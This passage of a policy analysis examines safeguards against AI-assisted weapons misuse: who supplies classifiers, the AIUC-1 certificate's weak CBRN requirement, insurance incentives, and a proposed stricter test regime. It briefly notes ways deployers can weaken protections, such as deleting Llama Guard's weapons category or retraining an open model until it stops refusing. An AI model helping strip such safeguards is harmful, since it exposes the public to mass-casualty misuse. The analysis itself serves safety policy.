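| Limiting what the model can do | Removing dangerous material from training data; making a model "unlearn" it | AI developer |
| Shaping how it behaves | Training it to refuse | AI developer, or a deployer that retrains open weights |
| Detection and intervention | Classifiers; monitoring users over time | AI developer or deployer |
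| Access control | Gradual release; identity checks | AI developer for release, either for identity checks |
| Support for outside defences | Screening of DNA orders | DNA suppliers and governments, with developers' help |

When the taxonomy came out in July 2025, every AI developer in the forum mentioned refusal training and automated monitoring of inputs and outputs in its safety framework, but only some mentioned custom-trained classifiers.

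A deployer that pays for access to Claude gets Anthropic's safeguards and can add its own, drawing on things it may know that Anthropic doesn't, such as whether a user is a registered pharmacist. A deployer that runs an open-weights model gets only whatever refusal training the developer gave the model. It has to detect misuse itself, using free classifiers that are little help against hidden biological threats.

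Unlike a guardrail vendor, such a deployer runs the model itself, so it can read the activations and could use a probe at almost no extra cost. Training the probe is harder, because someone has to write the constitution and generate thousands of examples, including harmful ones. A tutoring company should not be producing weapons instructions to train a filter. The developer of the open model is better placed to train the probe and could publish it with the weights. Cloud hosts could then switch it on for all their customers at little cost.

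As with Llama Guard, someone who downloads the weights could leave the probe out. The Frontier Model Forum warns that safeguards on proprietary models may eventually become obsolete if other developers train equally capable models without them. It considers defences outside AI, such as screening DNA orders, especially important in that case.

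## AIUC-1: a certificate and insurance that ask for catastrophic-misuse guardrails

A deployer that runs an open-weights model has to arrange its own protection against weapons misuse, but would gain almost nothing by paying for it. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that certifies AI agents and arranges insurance for them, could give deployers a reason to pay. Its standard, AIUC-1, calls for guardrails against CBRN misuse, but its wording apparently allows a deployer to comply by filing its model supplier's test results.

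### What a filter is worth to the deployer

Suppose a deployer can lose at most $20 million, because that is all it owns. Each year its service has a one-in-a-million chance of contributing to a catastrophe that costs society $1 trillion. It also has a 10% chance of an everyday incident, such as a leak of customer records, that costs the deployer $1 million. If a filter halves a yearly risk $p$ of a loss $L$, it saves on average

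$$\text{saving} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,p\,L$$

| | Everyday incident | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance | 10% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Loss to society | $1 million | $1 trillion |
| Loss to the deployer | $1 million | $20 million |
| Filter saves society, per year | $50,000 | $500,000 |
| Filter saves the deployer, per year | $50,000 | $10 |

If each filter costs $30,000 a year, the deployer gains $20,000 by buying the everyday filter and loses $29,990 by buying the catastrophic-misuse filter. It therefore turns the second one down, although society would gain $470,000 from it. The catastrophic-misuse filter would pay for itself only if the deployer's yearly chance of contributing to a catastrophe were about 1 in 333, 3,000 times higher than in the example.

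These numbers are invented, and the result depends most on the one-in-a-million chance. For a hotel's booking assistant, the true chance might be one in a billion. The filter would then save society only $500 a year, and nobody should buy it at that price. The deployer's $10 saving depends much less on the assumptions. Owners who dread bankruptcy might value survival at ten times what the company is worth, but that raises the saving only to $100. Some owners would pay out of conscience, but other deployers will accept this protection only if it is nearly free or comes with something else, as Constitutional Classifiers do with Claude.

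### How a company gets the certificate

Rune Kvist, an early Anthropic employee, and Rajiv Dattani, former chief operating officer of the AI testing organisation METR, founded AIUC, according to TecnoAndroid's *AIUC-1*. Neely (2026) reports in *AIUC $40m* that the company launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors and had raised another $40 million by September 2026.

AIUC sent regulators a full copy of its standard in July 2026, with AIUC's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a response to a consultation by the Financial Stability Board. That version has 51 active requirements in six domains:

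| Domain | Requirements | What they mostly cover |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Leaks of personal data, trade secrets and passwords |
| Security | 10 | Prompt injection, jailbreaks, access to the system |
| Safety | 12 | Offensive content, risky advice, off-topic answers |
| Reliability | 4 | Invented facts, unauthorised use of tools |
| Accountability | 15 | Logs, failure plans, checks on suppliers |
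| Society | 2 | Cyberattacks and CBRN weapons |

A company that wants the certificate first works out which requirements apply to its agent. An accredited auditor then collects evidence that the company meets them, and AIUC tests the agent and decides whether to issue the certificate. Schellman (2026), a compliance firm, announced in February that it had become the first accredited auditor. Mindgard, which sells AI security testing, says in its guide *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026) that a certificate lasts 12 months and that the holder must pass new technical tests every quarter.

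The tests involve more than 5,000 simulated attacks and difficult situations, though Mindgard cautions that many are variants of the same techniques. AIUC models the scenarios on documented failures of real AI systems, from false answers to prompt injection. This works well for harms that companies have already suffered many times, but there are few if any past cases of AI-assisted mass killing to model scenarios on.

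At least five companies have the certificate. AI Era's *AIUC-1*, an unofficial summary, lists UiPath, the customer-service company Intercom and the AI voice company ElevenLabs. Fieldguide (2026), which makes software for auditors and advisers, announced its certification in May. Lovable, whose agents write software for people who mostly can't program, followed in August (Stan, 2026, *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance*). The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a nonprofit, added AIUC-1 to its public registry of security certifications in June, so buyers can now look up certified companies there.

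### What F001 and F002 ask for

The two requirements in the Society domain have almost the same wording. F001 requires a company to "implement or document guardrails" against misuse for cyberattacks. F002 requires the same against "AI-enabled catastrophic system misuse", and lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in brackets.

Under each requirement, AIUC lists measures that a company should take and others that it may take. F002 lists only one measure that a company should take, which is to provide "results of testing from foundation model developer on CBRN capabilities and mitigations". The company may also monitor conversations for signs of weapons development, set up real-time alerts, and keep records of suspicious questions and the agent's answers. F001's optional measures include automatically blocking requests for help with a cyberattack, but F002's don't include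 blocking.

Read literally, F002 lets a deployer comply by filing its supplier's documents. This may be reasonable for a company that builds on Claude, because the documents describe safeguards that Anthropic runs on the company's traffic.

The same paperwork could reveal very little about the safeguards of a company that runs a downloaded model. A company deploying OpenAI's open-weights gpt-oss models, for example, could file OpenAI's study of the worst harm those models could do. That filing would be honest and complete even if no classifier checked messages on the company's service. F002 also sets no pass mark, so a report showing that a model knows a great deal about pathogens would seem to count as much as a reassuring one.

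AIUC gave the Financial Stability Board much stricter advice about financial companies. It argued that assessing the underlying model alone "cannot establish whether this configured deployment is appropriately controlled", and that a supplier's certificates and test reports are only a starting point. In AIUC's defence, a bank's agent might make an unauthorised payment because of how the bank set it up, whereas knowledge of nerve agents comes mainly from the model. But deployers can also weaken protection against weapons misuse by deleting Llama Guard's weapons category, raising Azure's violence threshold or retraining an open model until it stops refusing.

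F002 may not apply to every certified agent. AIUC's online registry marks some requirements and measures as mandatory and others as supplemental, and AIUC selects the ones that apply to each agent. A guide to the standard by Mindgard, a security vendor, describes the Society domain as covering biased decisions and harm to particular groups, and doesn't mention weapons. If F002 were causing applicants much trouble, a vendor explaining the standard to customers would probably have mentioned it.

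Other parts of AIUC-1 create more demand for classifiers. B005 asks companies to use automated moderation tools to filter inputs before they reach the model, and suggests buying them from outside vendors. A company could meet this with Azure AI Content Safety, which caught about half of plain CBRN requests in the BELLS-O test, or with OpenAI's free moderation service. C010 requires outside experts to test the agent for harmful outputs at least every three months. The harmful outputs it lists are distressed or angry responses, risky advice, offensive content, bias and deception.

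A company can get outside tests on weapons questions by adding CBRN misuse to its own list of risks, because C012 then requires experts to test for that risk every quarter as well. This is optional, however, and a company that expects to save $10 a year has no financial reason to do it.

At least one vendor has built a product around the two requirements. Aguardic's *AIUC-1 Societal Safety Controls* is a set of rules that detects CBRN instructions, blocks the planning of mass harm and flags biological research that could be misused. Even a loose requirement can evidently lead a vendor to offer a product. But Aguardic's description includes no test results, and a deployer that has already filed its supplier's report doesn't need the product to comply.

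### What the insurance pays for

ElevenLabs bought the first policy based on AIUC-1 in February 2026. Its software runs more than three million voice agents for customer support, sales and scheduling. AIUC's *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026) gives one example of a loss the policy could cover, from an agent telling a customer something false. TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), a summary of an interview with Kvist, describes the policy as covering financial loss from hallucinations (false statements by a model) and data leakage.

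By July 2026 a certified company could get up to $50 million of insurance, according to Drata (2026), which sells compliance software and works with AIUC. Drata also lists intellectual property infringement among the risks covered and describes the insurance as optional. Stan, writing about Lovable, says that certification and insurance came together, with the insurance provided through the Lloyd's of London market. Both arrangements may exist, but a certificate alone doesn't prove that the agent is insured.

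None of these accounts mentions mass-casualty events, either as covered or as excluded. The risks they name fit such an event badly. An AI agent that gives a user correct instructions for making a nerve agent hasn't made anything up, and it may not have leaked anyone's data. Commercial policies also commonly exclude nuclear losses, and many exclude chemical and biological attacks, so it would be surprising if an insurer had agreed to cover them here without saying so.

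Even a policy that covered a catastrophe would pay only up to its limit. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026) reports that AIUC has estimated an AI catastrophe could cause about $100 billion in direct damage. A $50 million policy would cover 0.05% of that.

### The case that insurers reward prevention

Kvist argues that an insurer learns things a single company can't. He told Fortune (2025) that AIUC would track where agents go wrong, and that insurers can often require companies to take certain steps to get certified. At its launch, AIUC promised to tie the price and availability of insurance to its audit results, according to Insurance Journal's *AIUC Emerges From Stealth With $15M Seed* (2025). Stan finds this more convincing than a voluntary code of conduct, because somebody has to be willing to lose money if the safeguards fail.

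The argument is strong for everyday harms. In the example, the deployer's 10% chance of losing $1 million makes full cover worth at least $100,000 a year. The $30,000 filter would halve the expected claims, so an insurer could cut the premium by up to $50,000 for installing it. The deployer might have bought the filter without insurance, but only if it had known its risk was 10%. An insurer with hundreds of similar customers can work out that risk from their claims and see which filters reduce claims.

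By the same reasoning, the catastrophic-misuse filter would earn only a tiny discount. If the policy covered catastrophes up to $50 million, a one-in-a-million yearly chance of one would add $50 to the yearly premium, and a filter that halved the risk would save $25. If the policy excluded catastrophes, the discount would be zero. An insurer prices only the losses it must pay, and even with coverage, the other $999.95 billion would fall on people who have no contract with it.

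Covering more deployers doesn't solve the problem. If the insurer had 10,000 customers like this one and all of them installed the filter, it would save an average of $250,000 a year, but the filters would cost $300 million. The insurer has a better reason to pay for something all its customers can share. It could put $250,000 a year toward a shared set of weapons questions, for example, but would do so only if its policies covered such losses.

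Some insurers may be exposed to much larger losses than they realise. PYMNTS describes a July 2026 report by AIUC, written with researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI, which estimates that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI is "silent". This means that it sits in ordinary policies that neither mention AI nor charge for it. Insurers that discovered a share of a $100 billion loss in their books might start asking every customer about weapons filters. (Some people in the industry consider these warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new policies.)

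Three large insurers, AIG, W. R. Berkley and Great American, have asked regulators for permission to limit their liability for AI claims, according to S&P Global, which cites the Financial Times. *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a new policy for smaller companies that fills gaps as such exclusions spread. Excluding AI claims costs an insurer much less than testing thousands of customers' filters, and it removes any reason the insurer had to care whether the filters work.

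### Who checks the checker

AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. The security specialist Lenny Zeltser compares this arrangement to the credit rating agencies, which took fees from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that selling insurance gives the company a reason to certify strictly, since losses on certified agents would hurt AIUC.

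AIUC's stake in those losses is smaller than this suggests. Mindgard reports that AIUC isn't a licensed insurer. It designs the policies, sets the prices and earns a commission, while a partner such as the insurer Beazley pays the claims. Part of AIUC's commission may depend on claims staying low, so careless certificates could still cost it money, though much less than they would cost the insurer.

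The founders' reply depends on claims arriving reasonably soon. If AIUC certified agents that leaked data, its partner would notice within a year or two. Mass-casualty attacks are too rare for claims to expose bad certification this way. With 1,000 certified deployers, each with a one-in-a-million yearly chance of contributing to a catastrophe, the average wait for the first one would be 1,000 years. AIUC could therefore accept worthless evidence under F002 for decades without it showing in the claims record.

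### What F002 would have to demand

The certificate could create demand that the insurance can't. Companies want it because it helps them sell. AIUC says Fortune 500 purchasing departments increasingly ask AI vendors for outside proof of safety, and Stan describes Lovable's certification as aimed at those departments. If a certificate helps win a $500,000 contract, a vendor will accept a $30,000 requirement that doesn't reduce its own risk. AIUC could therefore make companies buy protection against catastrophic misuse by tightening one requirement, even if no insurer ever covers the losses.

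| | F002 as written | A version that would create sales of effective classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The developer's tests of its model | Tests of the service that the deployer runs |
| Protection in operation | Optional monitoring | A classifier that blocks dangerous requests or sends them to an expert |
| Tester | The developer | An outside expert, every quarter |
| Pass mark | None stated | Minimum recall on hidden threats, and a maximum false-positive rate on routine science |

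The choice of test questions matters most. If AIUC tested only plain requests for weapons, a deployer could pass by downloading Qwen3Guard, which caught every plain CBRN prompt in BELLS-O. That would improve a service that had no filter, but it would not pay anyone to build a better one. To create demand for better filters, the test would also need to include hidden threats like those in LatchBio's tasks.

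AIUC might, for example, require a classifier to catch 80% of hidden threats and flag no more than 5% of routine biology. Llama Guard 4 would fail both requirements, judging by its results in LatchBio's test. The false-positive limit is essential because a deployer could otherwise pass by blocking all biology. The test would also have to be fairly large, because with only 50 threats, a classifier that truly catches 80% could easily score anywhere from about 69% to 91%.

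No product has publicly met a standard like this, so AIUC would probably have to start with a lower pass mark and raise it. It would also need biologists to write the questions and a way to keep them secret. AIUC-1 already includes a provision that companies restrict access to records of their security tests, and one set of questions would serve many applicants, so the cost per company could be modest.

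A deployer should still be able to rely on its supplier's safeguards when they are running on the deployer's service, because making every company that uses Claude buy a second weapons classifier would waste money. The deployer could show that the safeguards are on and that it hasn't weakened them, and file new evidence whenever it changes the model. AIUC's advice to the Financial Stability Board already lists changes to a model, its training or its safety settings as reasons to reassess a system.

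The full requirement would then apply mainly to companies that run open-weights models or specialised biological tools, which predict or design features of biological systems. The Frontier Model Forum notes that safeguards designed for language models may also be useful for these tools. A small laboratory that built its own tool may have no CBRN report from a developer to file, so it would need outside testing under any sensible reading of F002.

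If AIUC certified 500 companies and a fifth of them had to buy a classifier at $30,000 a year, vendors would earn $3 million a year from the requirement, which could support a small team of specialists. That is small compared with what security companies have paid for guardrail startups, but the revenue would depend on whether the classifier worked, which is rarely true of spending on weapons filters now.

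AIUC would take a commercial risk by tightening F002, because certification is voluntary and a company that found the new tests too expensive could leave and buy insurance elsewhere. AIUC could reduce this risk by starting with biological tools, where customers are more likely to understand why the test exists.

A voluntary certificate would also miss many of the services an attacker would prefer, such as anonymous chatbots and downloaded models, because the people who run them have no corporate customers requiring one. The companies that want a certificate mostly sell to large businesses, which know who their employees are and can investigate them.
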